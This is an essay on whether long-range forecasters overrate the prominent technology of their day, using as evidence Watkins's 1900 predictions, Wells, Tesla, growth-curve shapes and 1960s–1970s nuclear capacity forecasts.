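# Extrapolating the defining technology of the forecaster's own era

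## What counts as extrapolating an era's technology

Critics of long-range forecasting often accuse forecasters of projecting whichever technology is most prominent and fastest-moving when they write: electricity around 1900, the atom in the 1950s, speed and spaceflight in the 1960s, artificial intelligence (AI) today. For example, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, part of an essay published in May 1961, the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the highest speeds that people had reached on foot, on horseback and by train, aeroplane and rocket. He extended the curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", adding that this might be too conservative.

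Stine used trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by extending the past path of a measured quantity. He applied it to the era technology of 1961, the one that was most prominent and seemed to be moving fastest when he wrote. Forecasters make the era-technology error when they give such a technology more weight, speed or reach than it turns out to have, and so underrate other developments.

The usual explanation for this extrapolation is salience, or how readily a technology comes to mind because of news coverage, spending and visible feats. Tom Vanderbilt, in Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot*, argues that forecasters assume whatever is salient today will play an outsized role later, and that new technology is usually the most salient thing around. The European Union Institute for Security Studies' *What we got wrong* similarly blames forecasters for standing too close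 to the present. Geels and Smit (2000), in *Lessons and pitfalls from failed technology futures*, add that people expect established technologies to continue along their current path forever.

The charge bundles together three claims, and any of them could hold without the others:

- (a) Attention: forecasts give the era technology a disproportionate share of attention.
- (b) Overrating: forecasts about the era technology err on the high side more than forecasts about other technologies do.
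- (c) Neglect: forecasters miss or underrate technologies that were not salient.

The claim about attention needs a standard of comparison. If a third of the predictions in a 1960s volume concern space, that share is lopsided only relative to how much space later mattered, which people can measure in several ways. Lopsided attention also doesn't imply that any single prediction is false. *Asking the wrong questions* (2017) makes this point about periods of fundamental technological change, when people tend to make predictions about the wrong things rather than wrong predictions.

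Testing whether people overrate their era's defining technology requires comparing forecasts about it with forecasts about other things. In his essay, Stine applied the same kind of curve to life expectancy and energy, and found that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that one person would command the output of the Sun by 1981. Forecasts that overrate everything are poor evidence that people overrate the era technology in particular. *Failed technology futures* (2000) offers a rival explanation, that sweeping early promises are inherent in technological development because expectations help to move a technology along. If so, young technologies attract inflated forecasts whether or not they are famous, and salience may add little.

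The standard examples for the neglect claim come from communications and computing. *Technological predictions*, a survey of forecasts made between 1903 and 1970, found that people did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or software in its present form. The most ambitious communications device in the survey was a "television phone". Writers on the subject often add that 1950s science fiction had rocketships but only male pilots, or that a 1960s film about the office of the future showed no women in it. These failures to foresee social change could have happened even if forecasters had weighed every technology correctly, so they do not bear on (c) as stated here.

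### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Much of the argument depends on the shape of curves. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper on world population, shows the main shapes side by side. N is the quantity and a is its growth rate, so N grows by aN per year.

If a stays constant, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If a falls steadily as N rises, growth follows the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a limit. If a rises as N rises, growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

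Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate, so that a larger population may be better at holding off hazards and may therefore grow faster. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, and N becomes infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The formula did well for decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. It gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, somewhat too many, and about 27 billion for 2020, when fewer than 8 billion were alive. The model had no term for people choosing to have fewer children.

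A smaller example shows how alike the three shapes look at the start. Take three quantities that each stand at 1 in year 0 and at 2 in year 10:

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 30 | 8 | – | 5.6 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 7.4 |

In year 5 the highest and lowest figures differ by about 7 percent, which is also the typical scatter of the population estimates around von Foerster's curve. Someone in year 10 with data of that quality would struggle to tell which path they were on. Ten years later the figures range from 3.6 to infinity.

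Growth in most physical quantities probably does follow an S-curve in the end, but knowing this does not help much in predicting when it will slow. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that early data carry a lot of information about the initial growth rate and almost none about the limit or the turning point. They construct an S-curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its limit, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements below that halfway mark would not reveal where it will stop. In practice, they find, fitted S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the present and the limit at about twice the current level, which is often far too low. Forecasts of the year in which world oil production would peak have failed in this way since the 1950s. There is a similar dispute about AI, where *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*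 (2026) fitted an S-curve with an early plateau to data on software tasks that others read as exponential. The exponential reading still matched the plot at its last update in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

### Record performance, adoption and social effect

A forecast can correctly predict what a technology will do and still be wrong about whether anyone will buy it. Record performance is the best result ever achieved, not what ordinary users get. Adoption is how widely people use the technology, and social effect is what changes because they use it. The social effect can be large or small at any level of adoption.

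Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew as designed but was not widely adopted and, as EUISS notes, never made the necessary profit. The fax machine was widely adopted, but later than forecast. *Quote dump for Megamistakes* reproduces an account of it from *Megamistakes* (1989), a book by the marketing professor Steven Schnaars. In 1968 businesses used about 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, and one executive expected sales to climb to 500,000 within a few years. But the machines were expensive and very slow, and sales reached nearly 300,000 a year only in 1987, after prices had dropped and transmission had sped up.

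AT&T's picture telephone also worked, and Union Carbide liked it in a trial. A 1969 study for AT&T forecast that 3 million would be in use in the United States by 1985. Very few customers paid for the service, and Schnaars thought this was because seeing the other person added little to an ordinary call. Video calls later became common on smartphones and computers, so whether the forecast counts as correct depends on whether one scores the idea or the number and date.

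A technology's effect can also differ from how widely it is adopted. Vanderbilt cites the economist Robert Fogel's argument that the United States would have produced almost as much without railways, by using ships and canals. Vanderbilt also quotes the historian David Edgerton's comparison that the V-2 rocket was more advanced than the horse, but the horse contributed more to German conquests in the Second World War. A speed record is therefore weak evidence about how most people will travel, and travel statistics are not enough to establish how much a society has changed.

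### Why famous failures cannot give an error rate

Most of the evidence people cite on this subject consists of famous failures. *Megamistakes* is largely a series of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Flawed Forecasts*. Vaclav Smil's history of failed inventions uses a handful of cases for each type of failure, according to Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno optimism*. EUISS says explicitly that it studies things people expected that did not happen, and leaves out the things they missed.

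These are reasonable ways to learn how forecasts go wrong, but they cannot show how often, because twenty failures could come from 25 forecasts or from 2,000.

A larger problem is that people remember some failures more than others. Von Foerster's paper still draws attention after 66 years, which MacEachern attributes to its theatrical presentation, above all the exact date. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Suppose that forecasters in some decade make 200 predictions about the era's defining technology and 200 about everything else, and that 80 in each group prove too high. If later writers retell one in four of the failures about the defining technology and one in twenty of the others, their lists will contain 20 failures about that technology and 4 about everything else. A reader would see a five-to-one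 bias even though the error rates were identical.

People rarely retell dull forecasts, even when they prove useful. In *De geschiedenis van de toekomst* (2010), the KiM Netherlands Institute for Transport Policy Analysis reviewed 42 traffic and transport forecasts from 1970 to 2000 and judged that they had served satisfactorily as indicators.

Successful predictions can be selected in the same way. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, quote predictions gathered for the Chicago exposition of 1893 that well-to-do men would have telephones at home and that people would navigate in the air. Both came true, but a commenter in *Futurism’s Track Record* points out that there is enough pulp science fiction to find a plausible match for almost any invention. Some famous failed predictions also underestimated technology. Quartz's list includes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who declared heavier-than-air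 flying machines impossible in 1895.

### The four-way table

A fair test sorts forecasts by whether the technology was salient at the time and by whether the forecast overrated it. All four cells have occupants:

| | Overrated | Not overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Salient | Near-infinite travel speed by 1982 (forecast in 1961) | Businessmen carrying pocket computers by the 1980s (forecast in 1962) |
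| Not salient | Moving pavements as a $6 billion business in the 1980s (forecast in 1972) | Mobile phones, which most forecasters before 1970 missed |

Lists of failures include no examples from the top right cell. Schnaars thought most forecasts for new technological products were grossly optimistic, but he made an exception for computers, where even boastful predictions had come true. Some space forecasts also belong in this cell. Shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when no technology was more salient, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed trip to the Moon in about 2000, which was three decades too late.

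Testing claim (b) means comparing the share of forecasts in each row that were too high. If 60 of 100 forecasts about the era technology were too high, and so were 60 of 100 about other technologies, forecasters are optimistic in general and salience does not explain the errors. If the second figure is 30, the claim has support. Claim (a) concerns the row totals, compared with some later measure of importance. Testing claim (c) requires splitting the right-hand column into forecasts that were about right and forecasts that were too low. Because a technology that nobody mentioned will not appear in any collection of forecasts, the tester also has to start with the technologies that later mattered and check whether earlier forecasts mentioned them.

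Judging how salient a technology was requires evidence from the time, such as news coverage or budgets. Otherwise a spectacular failure will make a technology look like the fad of its day, and the test becomes circular. Forecasts from the same period are also not independent. *Back to the future again*, another review of Schnaars, describes the 1960s as dominated by the can-do allure of the Apollo programme. A hundred forecasts from people who shared that mood may provide little more information than ten.

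### What each kind of evidence can show

Forecasts written at the time show that an error occurred and what reasoning led to it. A complete set, such as every prediction in one volume, can also provide evidence of what forecasters paid attention to, which a hand-picked set cannot. Performance curves show whether and when a trend bent, but they don't show whether forecasters at the time believed in the trend, and they usually measure record performance rather than ordinary use.

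Scored collections of old predictions supply the missing denominator. Their weakness is that the results depend on which predictions are included and how the scorer judges them. A single overall figure, such as the 20 percent accuracy that Schnaars reported, also cannot separate the two rows of the table. Experiments on judgment, unlike archives, can vary the salience of a technology while holding the rest fixed. However, they differ from real long-range forecasting because a laboratory cannot wait thirty years to see whether a prediction comes true.

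Statistical studies of technology trends often rely on hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting method to past data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. This gives a baseline for how far a mechanical extrapolation misses through ordinary noise, even without bias. It works only for technologies with long, consistent records, and those tend to be the ones that survived. Economic theory offers a reason why some prominent technologies might deserve outsized weight. A general-purpose technology is used across most industries, keeps improving, and sets off further inventions in the industries that use it, so it can matter far more than its own sales suggest. The theory does not show in advance which technologies will fit this description or when their effects will arrive.

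## Forecasts for the year 2000 made around 1900

Electricity is the usual example of a defining technology from around 1900. The best-known forecast of the time, "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years", appeared in the Ladies' Home Journal, an American women's magazine, in December 1900. John Elfreth Watkins Jr., a magazine writer, compiled it by asking scientists and scholars what would happen in their own fields by 2001, and he printed their answers without names. The list therefore records expert opinion, although Watkins chose which experts to ask.

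### Watkins's list, item by item

The list has 28 items with headings, ten of which depend on electricity or wireless. The tables below compare each item with the United States in 2000. An item is right if its headline and most of its details came true, wrong if its headline proved false and little else important came true, and mixed otherwise.

| Items resting on electricity or wireless | By 2000 | Score |
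|---|---|---|
| Ready-cooked meals from "electric laboratories" | Ready meals and electric kitchen gadgets were common, but most households still cooked | Mixed |
| No coal for heating or cooking, because water power makes cheap electricity | Coal had left the home, but power stations burned it to make about half of all electricity | Mixed |
| Colour photographs by telegraph from any distance | Routine | Right |
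| Electric trains at 150 mph, crossing the continent in a day and a night | A few trains touched 150 mph, but the crossing took about three days | Mixed |
| Electric ships to England in two days | None | Wrong |
| Distant events on screens, with sound | Television | Right |
| Wireless telephones around the world | Routine | Right |
| Grand opera by telephone in private homes | Radio and recordings did the job | Right |
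| Vegetables grown by electric light and soil currents | Lamps in some greenhouses | Wrong |
| Drugs carried through the skin by electric current, and rays that show living organs | Scanners were routine, but patients still swallowed most drugs | Mixed |

| Other items | By 2000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 350 to 500 million people, with Nicaragua and Mexico in the Union | 281 million, and neither had joined | Wrong |
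| Americans an inch or two taller, living fifty years, in suburbs | Taller, but living about 77 years | Mixed |
| No C, X or Q in the alphabet | All still there | Wrong |
| Hot and cold air on tap from central plants | Common, but mostly from each building's own equipment | Mixed |
| No mosquitoes or flies | Plenty | Wrong |
| No food on open display, and liquid-air refrigerators | Refrigeration and hygiene laws, but open displays stayed legal | Mixed |
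| No streetcars, and all fast traffic above or below ground | Most streetcars had gone, but cars filled the streets | Mixed |
| Automobiles cheaper than horses, and in place of them | Horses had left the roads and fields | Right |
| Everybody able to walk ten miles | No | Wrong |
| Air-ships important in war but not in transport | Important in both | Mixed |
| Aerial fleets, forts on wheels, submarines | Bombers, tanks, submarines | Right |
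| No wild animals outside menageries | No | Wrong |
| Free university, school meals and medical care for pupils | Free meals for poor pupils, but no free university for all | Mixed |
| Shopping by pneumatic tube | Vans | Wrong |
| Oranges grown in Philadelphia, and southern fruit in winter | Only the imported fruit | Mixed |
| Strawberries as large as apples | No | Wrong |
| Peas as large as beets | No | Wrong |
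| Black, blue and green roses, and any flower in any colour | No | Wrong |

The totals are:

| | Right | Mixed | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity or wireless | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Everything else | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |

Several of these judgments are doubtful. The item on hot and cold air is in the second group because it mentions electricity only as a comparison. The item on ready-cooked meals is mainly about wholesale cooking, and a stricter count would exclude it, leaving nine electrical items. Opera did reach homes, but by a different method from the one in the headline. The automobile item is right that cars would replace horses but wrong about the price, since a new car in 2000 cost more than a horse had in 1900, even after inflation. The alphabet item also includes a good forecast about the spread of English, so a generous marker might count it as mixed.

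If a grader changed the opera prediction from right to mixed and the prediction of taller Americans to right, three of the ten electrical predictions would be right, compared with three of the other eighteen. Even the original gap, four of ten compared with two of eighteen, is weak evidence, because four or more of the six right predictions would fall among the electrical ones by chance about one time in ten.

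The list still counts against the idea that forecasters in 1900 overrated electricity in particular, because its optimism was general, like that of Stine's curves of 1961. Six of the ten electrical items were too optimistic, as were about fourteen of the other eighteen. The fruit and flower forecasts failed almost completely, although nobody now regards horticulture as the defining technology of 1900.

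Whether the list gives too much attention to the technology of its time is harder to settle. Electricity takes up more than a third of the list, but it mattered in nearly every part of American life by 2000, so that share is not obviously too large. Automobiles appear in six items, and they changed daily life about as much as Watkins's experts expected.

### Sending messages and sending power

All four correct electrical predictions concern communication. In 1900, when wireless carried telegraph code over fairly short distances, the Ladies' Home Journal predicted that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic would talk to his wife in Chicago. The prediction went far beyond what wireless could do at the time, but it was correct, as was the prediction that automatic exchanges would connect calls without an operator.

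Some of these forecasts extended existing technology. Watkins noted that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in the Boston of 2000, described live concerts piped into homes by telephone. The forecast of television was much further beyond what anyone could do in 1900.

The six items about other uses of electricity were all mixed or wrong. Watkins's experts were still right to expect wide use of electricity, since electric light, motors and appliances reached almost every American home, although they took decades to spread through the economy. The experts were often wrong to assume that electricity would be the best way to do a particular job. For instance, they expected it to replace coal for heating and did not consider gas, which heated more American homes than electricity did in 2000.

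In a 1900 article for the Century Magazine, the inventor Nikola Tesla forecast that both messages and electric power would be sent without wires. The Public Domain Review's *Earthen Messages* describes his plan for a planetary messaging system that would use the earth in place of cables. For power, according to an extract in Tesla Universe's *Wireless Electricity* (1900), he proposed terminals 30,000 to 35,000 feet above sea level, working at 15 to 20 million volts, which would transmit thousands of horsepower over hundreds or thousands of miles. He expected countries with waterfalls, such as Switzerland and Sweden, to live by exporting power, and people to turn deserts into gardens. Tesla admitted that he had not yet sent an industrially useful amount of power over a great distance, but he thought his model plants had proved the system workable.

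Worldwide wireless communication arrived, though not by Tesla's method, but worldwide wireless power did not. A radio receiver can work with a tiny fraction of the transmitted energy because it amplifies what it picks up. Powering a factory requires most of the energy to arrive, and without a wire to confine it, most of it spreads out and is lost. Anyone who extrapolated from the rapid progress of wireless in general would have missed this difference.

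A June 1900 review, reproduced in Tesla Universe's *Sensational Announcements from Nikola Tesla* (1900), criticized Tesla's article for "wild speculation" equal to anything the newspapers had attributed to him. Tesla (1904), in *The Transmission Of Electric Energy Without Wires*, looked back on his early hopes and regretted "the smallness of realizations". Winans (1912), in *Wireless Power*, still told readers of a New York Sunday magazine that Tesla had perfected a practical system, which would eventually transform the world's economy.

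### Wells on roads and cities

The novelist H. G. Wells (1902; first published 1901) gave electricity much less prominence in *Anticipations of the reaction of mechanical and scientific progress upon human life*. He expected generating stations to supply all of a country's heat, but mentioned this only in passing, in a chapter on war. He considered a steam engine on a railway the natural symbol of the nineteenth century, and began his forecast with its future competitors. Even the choice of electricity as the technology of 1900 is therefore partly a product of hindsight.

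Wells expected motor trucks, motor buses and private cars that could travel 300 miles or more in a day. He thought bus companies would build special roads for motor traffic, with the two directions separated and bridges where routes crossed. This describes a motorway well, but he imagined thousands of miles of such roads in America, Germany and elsewhere by 1910, decades before large networks were built. He also expected most railway lines to survive the century, partly by carrying coal and timber.

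The moving pavement at the Paris Exhibition of 1900 may have misled Wells about city transport. He proposed filling a London underground tunnel with seven parallel platforms, each moving four miles an hour faster than the last, so that the fastest would run at 28 miles an hour. He doubted that this line would get them, but suggested that travellers thirty or forty years later would enjoy something similar.

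Wells's chapter on cities contains an early criticism of trend extrapolation, aimed at his own previous work. London's population had grown sevenfold in a century, and he had assumed that such growth would continue. He had imagined the resulting crowds packed into giant tenements along roofed streets. He now called this a "rule-of-three sum" and asked instead what limits the size of a city.

Wells based his forecast on the daily journey, which he put at no more than an hour each way. Within that limit, people on foot can live up to four miles from the centre, and people using horses up to about eight. Suburban transport at 30 miles an hour extends the radius to 30 miles and the available area to more than 2,800 square miles. Wells therefore expected faster transport to spread cities out, and he predicted that much of southern England would become available as a suburb of London by 2000. Suburbs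 did spread in roughly this way. His radius of more than 100 miles for better-off commuters was too large, though some people do travel that far.

Wells was less careful about ships. The experimental turbine vessel *Turbinia* had reached 34½ knots, and a later destroyer 41 miles an hour, so he had little doubt that ships would reach 50 and even 60 "within the next few years". Watkins's electric ships would have needed to exceed 60 miles an hour to reach Liverpool in two days. Ocean liners never reached either speed. Both forecasts extrapolated from a recent run of records, and Wells did not explain what might limit speed at sea, as he had explained what limits a city.

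### Aircraft before and after the first flights

Watkins and Wells made almost the same mistake about aircraft. Watkins's experts expected air-ships to become deadly weapons, but not to compete successfully with surface vehicles and ships for passengers or freight. If "air-ship" means only a powered balloon, they were right about transport, but the article also mentions "flying machines" in its military section and gives them no role in civilian travel.

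Wells left flying out of his chapter on transport. He explained in a footnote that he believed people would fly, but did not think it "at all probable" that flight would seriously change transport, partly because unusual motion makes people giddy and sick. In his war chapter he predicted a successful aeroplane long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950", and expected armies to adopt it at once. He thought whichever side won command of the air would see everything its enemy did and could bomb behind enemy lines. This was a strong forecast of air warfare, although he gave balloons a leading role and the aeroplane came far sooner than either date.

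Even the people closest to the work were often cautious about dates. In a 1908 speech reproduced in Aviation Quotations, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901, two years before they flew, he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

Forecasts changed once aeroplanes were in the news. Ptak (2019) reproduces a December 1911 magazine article reporting the aviator Charles K. Hamilton's view that builders could enlarge the existing aeroplane indefinitely, with speed and carrying power rising in proportion. In the article's vision of 1950, aeroplanes are a thousand feet long and fly from New York to London in the time it then took to reach Chicago. That length was more than four times that of the largest aeroplanes of 1950. Doubling every dimension of an aeroplane gives it four times the wing area but about eight times the weight. The travel time was about right, since the train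 to Chicago took most of a day in 1911 and airliners could reach London in less than that by 1950.

Forecasters went from neglecting aviation to predicting giant airliners, which fits the idea that they are swayed by whatever technology is prominent at the time. But this evidence is ambiguous, because the flights after 1903 also gave them good reason to expect more from aviation. Those who raised their estimates were mostly moving in the right direction.

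Forecasts of other developments were less accurate than those of flight. Wells could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, whereas Watkins's experts thought submarines would be able to destroy whole navies. Watkins's list also included a forecast of a fifty-year life, which was far too low, and omitted computing machines and nuclear energy. These omissions support the claim that forecasters miss technologies that are not yet salient. They do not show that enthusiasm for electricity caused the omissions, and electronic computers are themselves an electrical technology.

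### The French cards and what later editors kept

The French "En l'an 2000" picture cards seem to show a much greater interest in flight. The Public Domain Review's *A 19th-Century Vision of the Year 2000* notes that propellers appear everywhere in them, and argues that the artists could not think far enough beyond the technology around them. The subjects in Smithsonian magazine's *Could a Whale-Powered Bus Be the Future of Transportation?*, which is named after another card, include flying firefighters.

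The cards are difficult to use as evidence because their dates are uncertain. The Public Domain Review counts at least 87 cards, issued in 1899, 1900, 1901 and 1910. Gizmodo's *Jean-Marc Côté's Visions of the Year 2000 (1899)* changes the date of the images it reproduces from 1910 to 1899, and reports that the company behind them failed before it could distribute them, leaving one complete set of 50. An artist who drew a flying machine in 1899 was guessing at something nobody had yet achieved, while one who drew it in 1910, a year after Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel, was extending recent news. A card without a secure date therefore cannot show whether its artist was extrapolating a prominent technology. The artists were also making novelties for a toy or cigarette company, and they probably did not expect some of the things they drew, such as a bus pulled by a whale, to exist.

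Watkins's list is better evidence because the whole page survives, failures included. Later versions often lose that advantage. The BBC's 2012 article *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* leads with the successes and calls Watkins a civil engineer, probably confusing him with his father, who had worked as a railway engineer. The Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900* counts 25 predictions, although the magazine page has 28 headed items, and notes that each combines loosely related ideas. Separating those ideas could produce well over a hundred predictions and a different success rate.

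The surviving documents are also a small part of what people wrote. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) says that most forecasts are soon forgotten, but that Watkins deserves to be remembered. Wells reported that a bibliographer knew of more than a hundred books and pamphlets of fiction about the future, but Wells himself could list only a handful of serious forecasts. Watkins and Wells can show what some informed people had in mind around 1900, but a scored sample of American predictions from 1890 to 1940 is a better guide to how often such people were right.

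## Atomic-age forecasts and the nuclear capacity projections

Forecasters in 1900 left out nuclear energy, but by the mid-1950s it was one of the most prominent technologies in the world. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear energy, told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he expected an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives.

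Supporters of nuclear power later argued that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and drives every commercial reactor. The AEC had a secret fusion programme at the time. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rejects this reading in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found no sign in Strauss's papers that Strauss meant fusion, and the speech itself dealt with fission. A few days later, radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", and he repeated the prediction. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

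Wellock also concludes that Strauss was speaking for himself, not for the AEC. Strauss told his audience that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that he would make some as a private person. The power industry disliked the phrase, and one utility president called it a myth because even free fuel would have removed only a small part of a customer's bill. The phrase is therefore good evidence of one official's enthusiasm but not of what experts believed.

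In 1955 Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum-cleaner company, predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years. The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft, which had never flown when President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The AEC also wanted to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, a use that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included in their 1967 list of likely innovations. A 1962 test blasted a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert, but the United States never dug a harbour or canal this way.

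As with electricity in 1900, these forecasters were right about the technology but misjudged which jobs it suited. Reactors need heavy shielding, which a submarine can carry far more easily than an aircraft. Eklund, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in *Nuclear Power, Safety and Environment* that the world had more than a hundred nuclear-powered warships by 1974.

### Eight forecasts of American capacity in 1980

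Official forecasts of reactor capacity are better evidence than these promises because they gave numbers and dates, and forecasters revised them often enough to reveal a pattern. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, published in the IAEA's Bulletin in 1975, lists successive forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The forecasts are in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.

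The actual figure was 51.8 GW, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). The table compares each forecast with that figure and lists the number of reactors that utilities ordered in the same year. The order numbers come from Krymm and Charpentier's count in *Nuclear Power Development* and are not limited to the United States.

| Forecast made in | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Error | Reactors ordered that year |
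|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | −23% | – |
| 1964 | 75 | +45% | – |
| 1966 | 95 | +83% | 23 |
| 1967 | 145 | +180% | 33 |
| 1970 | 150 | +190% | 29 |
| 1971 | 151 | +191% | 30 |
| 1972 | 132 | +155% | 49 |
| 1974 | 102 | +97% | 52 |

The first forecast was too low, even though Strauss had made his promise eight years earlier. The forecasts became less accurate for nine years, although forecasts normally improve as the target date approaches.

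If enthusiasm caused the errors, they should have been largest when enthusiasm peaked. Reactor orders are a reasonable measure of enthusiasm, since utilities were committing money to them, but they match the errors only in part. Forecasts of 1980 capacity rose by half between 1966 and 1967, during the first wave of orders, but they were highest in 1971 and fell while orders climbed to their peak in 1974. One reason is that few reactors ordered after 1972 could have been running by 1980, so those orders did not justify raising the forecasts for that year. Davis (2019) reports in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* that the AEC's sample schedule of 1974 allowed eight years between signing a contract and starting commercial operation.

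The falling percentages also make the later forecasts look better than they were, because more of the capacity already existed when forecasters made them. A stricter test counts only the capacity still to be added. The yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* give the starting capacity for each forecast. In 1967, forecasters expected about 2.9 times as much new capacity by 1980 as utilities went on to add. The ratio was about 3.3 in 1971 and between 2.7 and 3.5 in 1974, depending on whether one counts from the start or the end of that year. Although forecasters had lowered their totals, they had improved little at predicting how fast utilities would complete reactors.

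### World capacity in 2000

Critics often cite a 1974 IAEA forecast that the world would have about 4,450 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The environmental news site edie rounds this to 4,500 GW. Goodman and Krymm reproduce the agency's September 1974 estimates, with 3,600 GW as most likely and 5,300 GW as the maximum. They do not give the 4,450 GW figure, which is exactly halfway between the two.

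Averaging the two figures is unfair to the agency. The maximum assumed that every constraint specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. Goodman and Krymm called it hypothetical and used it to test whether uranium supplies would be sufficient. The world had 349 GW in 2000, according to the Earth Policy Institute's *World Cumulative Installed Nuclear Electricity-Generating Capacity, 1970-2008* (2009), so the agency's most likely figure was about ten times too high, while the figure critics quote was nearly thirteen times too high.

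Other forecasts were similar to the IAEA's. Krymm, one of the agency's economists, had estimated 3,300 GW slightly earlier in *The World Energy Context*, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974) gave a range with a similar midpoint. Forecasters then reduced their figures almost every year. Some of the later figures come from *The International Nuclear Industry*, a chapter in a 1977 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power in Developing Countries* (1977).

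| Made in | Forecaster | World capacity in 2000 (GW) | Multiple of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Krymm | 3,300 | 9.5 |
| February 1974 | AEC | 2,450–3,950 | 7.0–11.3 |
| September 1974 | IAEA, most likely | 3,600 | 10.3 |
| 1975 | IAEA and OECD, lower bound | 2,005 | 5.7 |
| 1976 | US energy research agency | 1,540 | 4.4 |
| 1977 | IAEA | 1,403–2,227 | 4.0–6.4 |
| 1980 | Krymm and Charpentier | 1,030–1,650 | 3.0–4.7 |

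The highest forecasts for the year 2000 coincide with the peak in orders. But the price of oil had also quadrupled within a few months, which gave forecasters a second reason to expect more nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm calculated that the fuel for a kilowatt-hour would cost at most 0.4 cents in a nuclear plant and 1.6 cents in an oil-fired one. This saving would cover a nuclear plant's extra construction cost in three or four years. They reasoned that, on cost alone, every large new power station running around the clock from 1980 should be nuclear in countries without plentiful coal or hydropower.

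They knew this was too simple. They discussed shortages of finance, safety problems and public opposition, and limited their most likely case to about 40 percent of the world's electrical capacity. They also remarked that nuclear forecasts depended on the forecaster's optimism and on when they were made. Even so, they expected nuclear stations to supply more than half of the world's electricity by the end of the century. The actual share was about 17 percent.

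Goodman and Krymm's forecast was too high almost immediately. They expected 92 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 1975, the year their article appeared, but the Earth Policy Institute's figure for that year is 71 GW. They then projected growth of about 16 percent a year, to 3,600 GW by 2000, while actual growth averaged just under 7 percent. Their forecast was 1.9 times actual capacity in 1980, 2.7 times in 1985 and about four times in 1990.

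World nuclear capacity followed an S-curve. It grew by about 24 percent a year in the 1970s, 9 percent in the 1980s and less than 1 percent in the 1990s. Forecasters in 1974 expected growth to slow, since 24 percent a year would have produced about 15,000 GW by 2000, far more than they expected from all power stations combined. But they put the limit much too high, partly because they derived it from forecasts of electricity demand, which were themselves extrapolations.

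### How much of the error came from energy demand

Forecasters usually estimated nuclear capacity in several steps, described in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977). They started with future electricity generation and calculated the capacity it would require. They then subtracted the plants that would still be running or were already on order, and decided what share of the rest would be nuclear. If the demand estimate were double the actual figure and the nuclear share triple, the nuclear forecast would be six times too high.

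Demand forecasts were too high. Lane collected American forecasts based on conditions before the 1973 oil embargo, and their average for the country's total energy use in 2000 was 192 quads (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units). The IAEA's *United States of America* gives a figure for that year equivalent to about 99 quads, so the average forecast was nearly twice the actual use.

The AEC's 1974 report overestimated American nuclear capacity in 2000 by far more than it overestimated the country's total energy use. Its scenarios for total energy use ranged from 135 to 200 quads, or 1.4 to 2 times the outcome. Its range for nuclear capacity was 850 to 1,400 GW, or nine to fourteen times the outcome of about 98 GW. The government's next forecast, a year later, cut the low figure from 850 to 625 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

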